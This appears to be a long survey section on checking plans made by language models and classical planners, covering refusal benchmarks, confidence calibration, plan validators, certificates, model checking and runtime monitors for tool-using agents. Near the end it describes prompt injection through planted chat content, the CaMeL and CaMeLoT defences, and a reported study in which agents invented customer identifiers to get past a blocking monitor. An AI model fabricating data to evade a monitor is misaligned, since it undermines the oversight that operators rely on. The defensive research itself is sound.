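Tests of newer models mostly involve software tools. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, made 400 impossible tasks by adding contradictory requirements, leaving out information, removing tools or making images inaccessible. The table shows how often three models refused, as they should have:

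| Correct refusals (%) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 80 | 65 | 72 |
| Missing information | 40 | 43 | 19 |
| Missing tool | 75 | 65 | 16 |
| Inaccessible image | 89 | 16 | 53 |

A model's performance on one kind of impossible task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, detected most of the contradictions but few of the inaccessible images.

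Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, looked only at missing tools, on 1,036 tasks. They removed the tools that several strong models had all used to solve a task. People who checked a sample agreed that about 94% of the resulting tasks were impossible. The researchers told each model to decide whether the task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models, wrongly going ahead on 23.5% of the tasks, while the worst model did so on 73.9%. Turning on a reasoning mode helped, and so did splitting the work between a planner and an executor, which cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Because these rates cover only impossible tasks, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so a user also needs to know how often a model refuses tasks it could have done.

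A model can correctly answer "impossible" without understanding why. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on problems about combining people's preferences, some of which have no solution. When the prompt no longer offered "no solution" as a possible answer, most models stopped detecting these cases. Some models answered "no solution" much more often on larger problems, apparently because they had abandoned the calculation. These are not planning tasks, but the same could easily happen with plans. A model that answers "there is no plan" may only have failed to find one, whereas a complete search that has examined every reachable state without finding a plan has proved that none exists.

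### Does a model know when it will fail?

If no feature of the task predicts failure well, the model's own confidence might. Stated confidence can be accurate in two ways. It is calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates if the model is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort the tasks into bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the N tasks, with average confidence c_b and success rate y_b, then

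calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) · |y_b − c_b|

They measure discrimination as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. By the usual convention, a tie counts as half a pair, so a planner that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and random confidence scores about the same. A third measure, the Brier score, depends on both qualities. Their version is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence on a task and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

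Two imaginary planners that each solve 60% of their tasks show the difference:

| | Always states 60% | States 90% on successes, 80% on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1 | 0.62 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The constant 60% estimate from one planner is accurate on average but doesn't help users decide which plans to check. Although the other planner's estimates are much too high, a user who has seen its past results can reject every plan rated below 85%.

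Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. So on GAIA's open-ended tasks, the models' confidence scores became a better estimate of how often they succeed, but not a better indicator of which tasks they had failed.

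Most models were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Keeping only the answers with the highest confidence hardly improved accuracy for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their own successes. Some apparent overconfidence in tests of this kind comes from faulty answer keys that mark confident, correct answers as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified, and calibration was noticeably better on these than on the full set of 50.

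The models reported their confidence after finishing each task, with access to the full record of their work. These reports are useful for deciding whether to trust a finished plan, but they come too late to prevent an action the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund. A forecast made before the task starts would be based on less information and would presumably be less accurate.

### Conformal prediction

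Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, into a guarantee about how often the right answer is among a set of candidates. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots with LLM planners. Its system, KnowNo, has the model list several possible next actions, reads the probability the model gives each, and keeps every action above a threshold. The robot carries out the action if only one is left and asks a person if there are several.

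The threshold comes from a set of N example tasks for which people have marked the right action. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model was far off. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, KnowNo sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q, the threshold is a probability of 1 − q.

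Suppose there are 19 examples and the aim is 90%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose someone asks it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. If the model gives picking up the metal bowl a probability of 0.40 and picking up the plastic bowl 0.55, the robot keeps both actions and asks which bowl to use. If the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.90, it picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

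If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the right action is above the threshold. This proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the threshold will be low and the robot will ask for help more often.

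If each step of a ten-step plan has a 90% guarantee and errors are independent, the guarantee for the whole plan is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). KnowNo avoids this by treating a whole sequence as one example and using the lowest probability the model gave to a right action anywhere in it. The guarantee then covers all the steps together.

The guarantee depends on the new tasks being like the examples, the model's list containing a right action, and people answering the robot's questions correctly. If a warehouse adds new products after collecting its examples, or the provider updates the model, the old threshold may be wrong, and the method will not detect this. Many hosted models also do not provide their probabilities. A user could substitute another score, such as how often the model proposes an action over repeated runs, and work out a new threshold for it.

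Finally, the 90% is an average over tasks. If nine tenths of tasks are routine, it could be 95% on those and 45% on the rest. Separate thresholds for routine and unusual tasks would help, but they require enough examples of unusual tasks and a way to recognise new ones.

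## Validating a plan against a formal model

Validation checks a plan by simulating it step by step in a domain model. It uses only the plan and the PDDL files, so it works the same way whether the plan came from Fast Downward, a language model or a person.

A validator keeps a list of the facts that are true at the current point in the plan. The list begins with the facts of the starting state. The validator then takes the actions in order and does three things with each:

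1. It parses the action. The domain must contain an action of that name, and the plan must supply the right number of objects, of the right types.
2. It looks up the action's preconditions in the list. If any of them is false, it rejects the plan.
3. It applies the effects, which gives the list for the next action.

After the last action, the validator looks up the goal and accepts the plan only if the goal is true.

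Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, treat a state s as the set of its true facts. If action a makes the facts in del(a) false and those in add(a) true, the next state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The removal comes first, so a fact that appears in both sets ends up true. Here is the check applied to the invalid plan for the three-block task:

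| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | all true | the hand holds C, A becomes clear |
| 2 | put down C | all true | C is on the table, the hand is empty |
| 3 | pick up A | all true | the hand holds A |
| 4 | stack A on B | all true | A is on B, B is no longer clear |
| 5 | pick up B | "B is clear" is false | none: the validator rejects the plan |

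The hand is empty at step 5 and B is on the table, so only one of the three preconditions fails.

### What the diagnosis contains

The best-known validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in detail. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed mode names the action that failed, and a further option gives advice on repairing the plan. The advice lists only the conditions that are not met, and if an action needs just one of several alternatives, it lists them as a choice. For step 5, the advice amounts to making "B is clear" true.

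This is most useful when preconditions are long. In an example from Howey and colleagues, a factory machine has a complicated condition for starting, and the plan fails only because nobody has switched the machine on.

The diagnosis identifies the step where the plan first fails, which may come after the decision that caused the failure. In the example, the poor choice was picking up A at step 3. Someone following the advice could insert "unstack A from B" and "put down A" before step 5. The plan would then run to the end but fail the goal test, because A would be on the table. Adding "pick up A" and "stack A on B" at the end fixes this and produces the valid ten-step plan from the lecture notes, which is four steps longer than necessary. The same limitation applies when a program passes the diagnosis back to a language model.

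### Checking is much cheaper than planning

The time needed to check one action depends on how many preconditions and effects it has, usually a handful, so a plan that is twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The validator never has to choose between actions, and it needs to store only the current state.

Checking a plan usually takes much less computation than finding one, because a planner has to pick out the right actions among many wrong ones. For a problem with ten blocks, a planner with a poor heuristic may visit many millions of states. A sensible plan has at most 40 actions, so the validator updates its list of true facts at most 40 times. Abdulaziz and Lammich timed the validator VAL on 70 plans from VisitAll, a domain about visiting every cell of a grid, and the slowest check took about half a second.

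Checking each step of a plan takes little computation, but a plan can have an enormous number of steps. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 40 discs has about 1.1 trillion moves, although the task file would fit on a few pages. A validator that checked a million moves per second would need almost 13 days to check that solution.

### Numbers, time and continuous change

Howey, Long and Fox's group built VAL for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It also helped competitors learn the rules of PDDL, since few people read a formal definition in full and anyone can try a doubtful case on a validator.

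That competition used PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with numbers and time. Handling numbers requires only a small addition to the algorithm. The validator stores values such as a truck's fuel level alongside the true facts, checks them when a precondition requires it, and updates them when an action uses fuel.

Actions that take time are harder to check. Such an action can have conditions at its start and end, and invariants, which must hold throughout. For example, an elevator's door must stay closed while the elevator is moving. VAL splits the action into an instantaneous start and an instantaneous end, and checks the invariant between them each time another action changes something. If one action moves the elevator from minute 0 to minute 2 and another opens the door at minute 1, the check fails. An invariant applies only while its action runs, unlike a safety rule that covers the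 whole plan. Two actions may happen at the same instant only if neither changes a fact that the other needs.

In some models, quantities also change continuously. A car's acceleration changes its speed, and its speed changes the distance it has covered. VAL then has to solve differential equations to find each quantity as a function of time. It also has to check invariants over whole intervals, because a condition can hold at both ends and fail in between. One of the paper's examples is the condition

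t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3

The left side is 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but −1 at t = 1, so VAL must find the points where the curve crosses zero.

No program can do this for every equation, so VAL accepts only certain kinds. Howey and colleagues proved that every quantity is a polynomial in t if the model meets two restrictions. Rates of change must use only basic arithmetic, without dividing by a changing quantity, and no quantity's rate may depend on that quantity, even indirectly. VAL also handles some exponential functions, which the group needed for planning the operations of the Mars lander Beagle 2. Solar panels charged the lander's battery while the lander's activities drained it. Activities that were harmless one at a time could together push the charge below the safe minimum. VAL could find the period when this happened and report it to the people writing the plan.

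### Bugs in validators

A validator is also a program, and an error in it can let an invalid plan through. Abdulaziz and Lammich found such an error in VAL. VAL accepted an action that required (P OA OB), which was false, because it treated (P OA OB) and (P O AOB), which was true, as the same fact. This probably happened because the object names in both form the same string once the spaces are removed. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of roughly 1,400 plans for competition tasks. INVAL, a slower validator whose code follows the definition of PDDL more closely, could run forever on domains with circular type definitions.

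The crashes occurred on ordinary competition tasks, but Abdulaziz and Lammich found the wrong verdicts only on tasks from outside the competitions. They reported the bugs to the developers, so later versions may not have them. Still, the episode shows that an error of this kind can go undiscovered through years of use on thousands of plans.

Their solution was to prove a validator correct. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and a small core checks every step. Their mathematical definition of a valid plan took 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL. They then wrote a faster algorithm and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan meets the definition. Isabelle turned the algorithm into a working program. On the 70 VisitAll plans, the program's slowest check took 1.3 seconds,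 compared with 0.5 for VAL and 51 for INVAL.

The proof reduces how much users have to trust, but they must still trust the 50-line definition of PDDL and the code that reads the input files and prints the verdict, which the proof does not cover. The definition could differ from what people mean by PDDL. To reduce that risk, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several theorems that ought to follow from a sensible definition, for example that a well-typed action never produces a malformed state.

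That last gap can matter. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write verified checkers for the answers of general-purpose logic solvers, rather than for plans. As a test, the project swapped the routines that end one checker's program after a success and after a failure. The altered checker still passed verification, but it printed "verified" for every proof it should have rejected. The project then extended the verification to cover the choice of verdict. It also found errors in three existing proof checkers that could make them accept wrong proofs.

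*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) presents a second validator, built in Isabelle/HOL, for plans whose actions take time. VAL requires a minimum gap between actions that interfere with each other, and if the user sets this gap too large, VAL rejects valid plans. The verified validator calculates with exact fractions and accepts any gap above zero. In tests on domains from the 2014 competition, it always agreed with VAL. It was slower but never took more than a second. It does not support continuous change, so people would still have to rely on an unverified program to check a plan like Beagle 2's.

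### Proving that no plan exists

Simulating a plan shows whether it is valid, but cannot show that a task has no valid plan, because that would require ruling out every possible sequence of actions.

Planners can wrongly report that no plan of a certain length exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, studied planners that translate a task into a logical formula, which has a solution only if there is a plan up to a certain length. They built a translation, proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, and compared it with Madagascar, a leading planner of this type. Madagascar sometimes made this error. The verified translation was about ten times slower.

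Certificates, which came up earlier, let users check a planner's answer without having to trust the planner. A plan is its own certificate that a task is solvable. For unsolvable tasks, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, use a set of states with three properties:

- The starting state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- Every action that applies in a state in the set leads to a state that is also in the set.

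Any plan would have to begin inside the set and could never leave it, so it could never reach the goal.

Take the impossible goal from earlier, with A on B and B on A. One certificate is the list of all 22 states that can occur. A better one describes a set of states by naming pairs of facts that are never true together:

- "x is on y" excludes "y is clear", "y is in the hand" and "z is on y", where z is any other block.
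- "x is in the hand" excludes "x is clear", "the hand is empty" and "y is in the hand", where y is any other block.
- "A is on B" excludes "B is on A".

The starting state obeys these rules and the goal breaks the last one. A checker then has to confirm that no action leads from a state that obeys the rules to one that breaks them. For example, A must be in the hand before it can be put on B, and B cannot be on A while A is in the hand. For 100 blocks, the rules amount to about half a million pairs of facts, while the number of states has more than 150 digits. Eriksson and colleagues proved that a program can check certificates made of such pairs in polynomial time.

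Eriksson and colleagues also modified Fast Downward to write certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks with two heuristics. With the first, the ordinary planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable within its limits. The modified planner produced certificates for 136, and the checker confirmed 123 of them. With the second, the corresponding figures were 223, 191 and 155. The failures came from running out of time or memory, even though the checker had four hours per certificate and the planner only half an hour. The researchers describe the software as an unoptimised first attempt.

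Some unsolvable planning tasks will always have certificates that are too large to check quickly. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that are short and quick to check, where "short" means polynomial in the size of the task. If every unsolvable planning task had such a certificate, NP would equal PSPACE, which few computer scientists believe. Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that checking a certificate can therefore take as long as solving the task.

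Researchers have begun to verify these checkers too. *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (2026), a master's thesis, set out to replace an unverified C++ checker with one proved correct in Lean, another proof assistant. The resulting program is the *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*. For actions that take time, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate the task into a network of timed automata, a kind of state machine with clocks, for which a verified certificate checker already existed. They also proved the translation correct, because a certificate for the automata would prove nothing about the original task if the translation were wrong.

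Language models do not produce such certificates by default. In principle, a model could support its answer with a set of rules like the one above, and the checker would treat those rules like any other certificate.

### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A validator can add up the cost of a plan but cannot determine whether a lower-cost plan exists. It accepts both the six-step and the eight-step plan for the three-block task. It would also have accepted all of Astra's overlong solutions to the harder sliding puzzles.

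A certificate of optimality combines a valid plan with a proof that no shorter plan exists. In the three-block task, one could give each of the 22 states a number so that the starting state has 0, the goal state has 6, and no action raises the number by more than 1. Any plan must then have at least six actions. Each state's shortest distance from the starting state can serve as its number, and a checker can confirm that the numbers meet these conditions without searching for a plan.

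*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) introduced two kinds of certificate for showing that a plan is optimal. In its experiments, checking the certificates was computationally demanding but feasible, and all of them passed. According to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), one kind is generally impractical because it makes the task exponentially larger, and the other suits only some planning algorithms.

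Dold and colleagues instead express the proof as linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. Their certificate describes pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. The description must include the starting state at cost 0, stay true after every action, and exclude every goal state at a cost below the plan's. VAL checks the plan and calculates its cost, and VeriPB, an existing proof checker, checks the inequalities.

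A\* can generate this proof while it searches. Dold and colleagues show that this increases A\*'s running time by at most a constant factor, provided that justifying the heuristic's estimates also adds at most a constant factor. But the proof contains an entry for every state that A\* expands, so a plan of 50 actions may need a proof with millions of entries.

Language models have written proofs for this work. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* formalizes Dold and colleagues' theory in Isabelle. Earlier models wrote the first part under human guidance, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest with little help. Isabelle checks every step of the proofs, so readers need to examine only the definitions and theorem statements.

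### From "valid" to "will work"

A valid plan reaches the goal in the model. To conclude that it will reach the goal in the world, one needs four more premises:

1. The validator is correct.
2. The model matches the world.
3. The starting state in the task file is the real one.
4. Each action, when someone carries it out, has the effects that the model gives it.

If P meant "the door between these two rooms is open", and the rooms had the names in the example, the bug in VAL could cause it to approve a plan that sends a robot through a closed door. A verified validator makes such an error very unlikely, but it doesn't make the other premises any more certain.

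The Blocksworld model does not include weight, size or shape, so "stack A on B" is valid in the model even if B is a ball and A would roll off. A person or language model writing a domain model has to decide what to leave out, and may omit something important. The goal can also be incomplete. Howey and colleagues note that people planning space operations may have political, secret or changeable goals that no planning language can express, so a plan can meet every goal in the file and still be useless to them.

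The starting state usually comes from sensors or a database. Suppose a camera misses a small block D on top of B. The six-step plan is valid for the state in the file, but at step 3 the robot reaches for B, which has D on it. Software agents have the same problem. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) rechecks an action's preconditions just before carrying it out, and it can trace every value it uses to a source, such as the user's message or another program's response. The paper acknowledges that the source may still supply a wrong value. For example, an agent could follow a valid plan to book a hotel and send the confirmation to an address the customer stopped using last year.

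Finally, actions can fail even when the model and the starting state are accurate. A gripper, for example, sometimes drops what it picks up. If each grasp succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, all three grasps in the six-step plan succeed about 94% of the time, and all four in the eight-step plan succeed about 92% of the time. Neither Fast Downward nor a language model can prevent these failures, but the robot can limit the damage by observing the blocks after each action. Validation is so fast that the robot can then recheck the rest of the plan from the observed state. If B has slipped out of the gripper, "stack B on C" fails the check, and the robot can request a new plan before it moves again.

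## Checking safety rules and time constraints before execution

A valid plan can still do something unacceptable on the way to its goal. Suppose that in the three-block task, block C is heavy and block B is fragile, so C must never stand on B. The eight-step plan puts C on B at step 2 and lifts it off at step 3. A validator accepts both this plan and the six-step plan, which never puts C on B.

Deleting "stack C on B" from the domain model would enforce this rule. Rules about order are harder to build in, because an action's preconditions concern only the current state. To require approval before a payment, the model would need an extra fact recording whether approval has been given. Temporal logic lets people write such rules separately from the domain model and check any plan against them.

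### Always, eventually and not before

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators to ordinary logic for describing how facts change over a sequence of states. Here are three rules for the blocks:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| C is never on B | G ¬(C on B) |
| C is on the table at some point | F (C on table) |
| The hand does not hold B before C is on the table | ¬(hand holds B) U (C on table) |

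A plan with T actions produces the states s₀, …, s_T. G ("globally") means a formula holds in every state, and F ("finally") means it holds in at least one. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means ψ holds in some state sᵢ and φ holds in every state before sᵢ. The six-step plan satisfies all three formulas. The eight-step plan satisfies the formulas with F and U, but violates G ¬(C on B) because C is on B in state s₂.

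The "until" formula also requires C to reach the table at some point. A plan that never moved C would violate it, even if the hand never touched B. Someone who wrote "no payment before approval" in this form would therefore reject a plan that rightly makes no payment and asks for no approval.

A plan can also break "always" and "eventually" rules at different times. If C must always stay off B, the plan breaks the rule as soon as C is on B, and no later action can undo the violation. If C must eventually be put on the table, the plan can still satisfy the rule with its last action.

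A program can test a fixed plan by simulating it, as a validator does, and evaluating each formula on the resulting states. This trace check is about as quick as validation. Linear temporal logic (LTL) originally described infinite sequences, so *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses a version for finite sequences.

### Plans with branches and loops

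A trace check covers only one sequence of states. Many software agents follow plans that branch depending on what a tool returns, so the same plan can run in several ways. Here is a plan for an airline's customer-service agent, loosely based on an example in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026):

1. Look up the reservation.
2. If it covers only one flight, go to step 4.
3. Check whether the customer has already flown any part of it.
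4. Cancel the reservation.

The airline forbids the agent to cancel a reservation before checking whether any of its flights have been flown. The plan passes if it is tested on a reservation with two flights.

A model checker examines every possible run. It takes a formula and a transition system, which consists of states, the possible moves between them, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. In this example, a state combines the next step with a record of whether the check has happened:

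| Next step | Check done? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | step 2, no check yet |
| 2 | no | step 3 or step 4, no check yet |
| 3 | no | step 4, check done |
| 4 | no | the agent cancels and breaks the rule |
| 4 | yes | the agent cancels and keeps the rule |

Step 2 has two successors because nobody knows beforehand what the lookup will return. The model checker starts at step 1, follows every move, and finds that the plan can reach step 4 without the check. It returns the run 1, 2, 4 as a counterexample, which shows how the violation happens.

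For any LTL rule, the model checker builds an automaton that accepts only the runs that break the rule, then explores the transition system and the automaton together. Here the automaton only has to track whether the check has happened.

A plan with loops has infinitely many possible runs, even when it has a finite number of states. Suppose the agent repeats step 1 whenever the database times out. The table keeps the same five rows, but step 1 can now also lead back to itself. The plan then violates the rule "the agent eventually cancels the reservation", with a run that repeats step 1 forever as the counterexample.

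If each action in the model has one outcome, a fixed plan has only one run, so a trace check is enough. Model checking becomes useful when there are branches, loops or unknown results. Ten yes-or-no branches in a row allow 1,024 runs, but if the paths rejoin after each branch, the model checker may need to examine only a few states per branch.

Removing step 2 makes the example plan pass, but the agent would then cancel the reservation whatever the check found. The rule requires only that the check happens. The version by He and colleagues also requires the check to cover the same reservation and find that none of its flights have been flown. A model checker cannot detect that a rule is too weak, so a person has to think of these conditions.

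### Rules from ordinary sentences

Few people can write temporal logic, so some systems have a language model translate the rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for everyday tasks like planning a week or cooking a dinner. GPT-4 writes a plan. It also sorts the user's requirements into six types, such as fixed times and order of events, and fills in an LTL template for each. The system translates the formulas back into English, and the user confirms or corrects them. The model checkers PRISM and Storm then test the plan and list any broken rules. VeriPlan's plans have no branches, as He and colleagues point out, so a trace check should give the same verdicts as model checking.

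Users can also set how strict each rule is. VeriPlan checks a random selection of the rules, and stricter rules are more likely to be selected. The same plan could therefore trigger a warning about a broken rule on one run and not on the next.

Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without some of its parts. They rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. When they could not correct the translated rules, five of them gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their requests. The study used questionnaire ratings and interviews, so it shows only that participants thought the plans were better. Dantas and colleagues cite it as evidence that model checking improved the quality of plans, which the study did not measure directly.

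The templates also illustrate how a formula can miss its intended meaning. For a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m., the paper gives

G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty

Since F allows any later time, a plan that schedules the party for Thursday satisfies this formula. Users could easily miss the problem because they see only an English version of the rule.

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a system for farm robots that can run without human confirmation. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 turns a farmer's request into a mission, while another separately turns the same request into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 checks whether they match the request. The model checker SPIN then tests the mission against the formula.

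The researchers tried 14 missions five times each. An attempt counted as a success only if the language models agreed, SPIN verified the mission, and the result matched what the user wanted. Eleven missions succeeded every time, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded overall. Vague wording sometimes made success less likely. One mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when the request gave exact thresholds, but only twice when it used words such as "low".

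One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. The language models had the field's dimensions, but the plan would still have taken the robot outside it. A mission with a 300-foot row, probably the same one, is listed with a 100% success rate. The obvious safety rule is "always stay inside the field", but the system can't express it in that form. It uses a restricted form of LTL that leaves out the "always" operator so that a finite run is enough to show that a formula holds. One could write "inside the field until the mission ends" instead, but the transition system would also have to track the robot's position. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such general constraints need checking as well as the sequence of actions.

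### An agent's plan as a program

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to agents that use software tools. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. CaMeL has a language model write the whole plan as a short Python program, then applies security rules to each tool call as the program runs. CaMeLoT turns the program into a transition system and checks it with the model checker nuXmv before any tool runs.

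Its rules use computation tree logic (CTL), which adds A for "on all runs" and E for "on some run". For a security team, one rule is that the agent must resolve every incident ticket it creates or pass it on to specialists:

AG (create ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate))

E is useful for conditional requests. For example, when a user wants a new password only if a bank transaction looks suspicious, the plan must make that step possible but not certain.

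The transition system also records where data came from. In one example, an agent reads messages in a chat channel, has a second language model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends him a message. A rule allows such messages only to trusted recipients. nuXmv rejects the plan and returns a run that ends with a message to an untrusted address. The plan may be what the user asked for, but an attacker could have posted a false address in the channel.

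Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security agent and seven unsafe variants of a safe plan, one for each rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven variants, while a simplified CaMeL rejected one. This was expected because the researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. The test does not measure how often agents write plans that break such rules.

A broader test used plans by Claude Haiku 4.5 for 97 office, banking and travel tasks, with no attacks. CaMeLoT still blocked 24 of the plans, which is a considerable drawback of its caution. Both systems allowed another 22 plans that did not do what the user wanted, so following the security rules does not show that a plan reaches its goal.

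CaMeLoT raises some false alarms because it ignores the conditions on branches and loops and treats every choice as possible. If a loop scans every attachment in an email, the transition system includes a run in which the loop ends before scanning any. A rule that requires a scan then fails, even if the email always has an attachment. Ignoring the conditions keeps the number of states small and does not hide violations. Some rules also depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the agent opens it. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies before execution and left the rest to CaMeL.

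### What an SMT solver decides

Listing states one by one works poorly when a plan depends on times or prices, because every possible value could need its own state. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can handle whole ranges of values at once. It takes a formula that combines logic with arithmetic, determines whether any values of the variables make it true, and returns an example if they do.

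Suppose a traveller lands at 14:30, needs 45 minutes to reach a museum that closes at 16:30, and wants to stay for 90 minutes. If the visit starts x minutes after landing, the constraints are

x ≥ 45 and x + 90 ≤ 120

The solver finds that no x satisfies both, since x would have to be at least 45 and at most 30. Changing the starting time therefore can't make this plan work. If the plan already specifies x, arithmetic is enough to check it, so a solver is mainly useful when some values are still undecided.

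A solver can also prove that a condition holds for every value by searching for a value that breaks it and finding none. Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, uses this method to check agents' plans. A language model writes a plan with branches, and the program verifier Dafny translates questions about the plan into formulas for an SMT solver.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent may cancel a booking made within the past 24 hours and must refuse otherwise. The plan has one branch for hrs ≤ 24 and another for hrs > 24. The solver looks for a value of hrs that fits neither branch and finds none, so the agent cannot get stuck there. If the model had written hrs < 24 for the first branch, the solver would have returned hrs = 24, a case neither branch covers. Dafny also checks that each tool receives acceptable inputs and that every run follows the airline's policy. It rejects the example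 plan because the plan never checks whether any flights have already been flown.

These proofs hold only if the descriptions of what each tool requires and guarantees are accurate, and solvers cannot settle every formula. If Soteria still lacks a complete proof after eight retries, it continues with the best partly verified plan. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria fully verified 65 of 68 plans when the model could build them from already verified parts, and 38 of 60 when the model had to write them from scratch.

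### How large a plan these methods can check

Dantas and colleagues conclude that existing systems verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, and that exhaustive model checking cannot handle tasks with hundreds of actions. The plans in the studies described here are similar in size. CaMeLoT's security plan has eight tool calls, the farm missions in the main results have 6 to 19 tasks, and Soteria's plans have a median of eight states when they use ready-made parts.

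But this range mostly reflects the sizes that researchers have tried, and the survey cites different papers for it in different places. In the farm study, longer missions caused difficulty because the language model made more syntax errors and hit its token limit. The survey also describes AgentProof, which checks diagrams of agents' workflows and took less than a second on diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes.

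Each extra action in a fixed plan adds one state, although Dantas and colleagues write that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Growth can be exponential if the transition system has to include everything an agent might decide to do. With ten options at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of 30 actions. The number of states also depends on how many facts have to be remembered, as it does for symbolic planners.

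Many agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the previous one, so there is no complete plan to check beforehand. The survey recommends monitoring these agents during execution. CaMeLoT and Soteria have the model write a branching plan first, so it can be checked before execution.

### Enforcing rules during execution

Checking a plan beforehand helps only if the agent follows it. In Soteria, a language model carries out the plan and can depart from it. A monitor therefore compares each proposed tool call with the rules and the calls made so far, and blocks any call that would break a rule. He and colleagues measured the effect of each part on 50 airline tasks:

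| Rule violations | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan with ready-made parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan removed few violations, and the monitor removed the rest. However, a monitor that only blocks calls cannot enforce an "eventually" rule. It can stop an agent from writing to a file it has not read, but it cannot make the agent reread the file afterwards to confirm the change. Soteria checks beforehand that the plan includes such follow-up steps, and checks at the end of the task that the agent carried them out.

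Blocking can also leave an agent stuck. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two small open models in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, and they often invented customer identifiers to try to get past a block. Soteria instead shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan. The survey also describes Agent-C, which uses an SMT solver while the model is writing a tool call to ensure that the call is permitted.

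Across 207 tasks and four language models, Soteria had no rule violations, while no other method avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks. Soteria's result was nearly guaranteed, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. They had also corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Each of the three benchmarks needed 24 to 41 formulas, which took a few hours to write.

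The number of completed tasks is a more independent measure. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks. The other methods completed at most 70% and 53.5% respectively, counting tasks in which the agent broke a rule. But on a set of long tasks with files and documents, Soteria completed 18.6%, while the same model without safeguards completed 30.2%. The model without safeguards completed only 11.6% of the tasks while keeping every rule.

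## Generating plans until one passes the check

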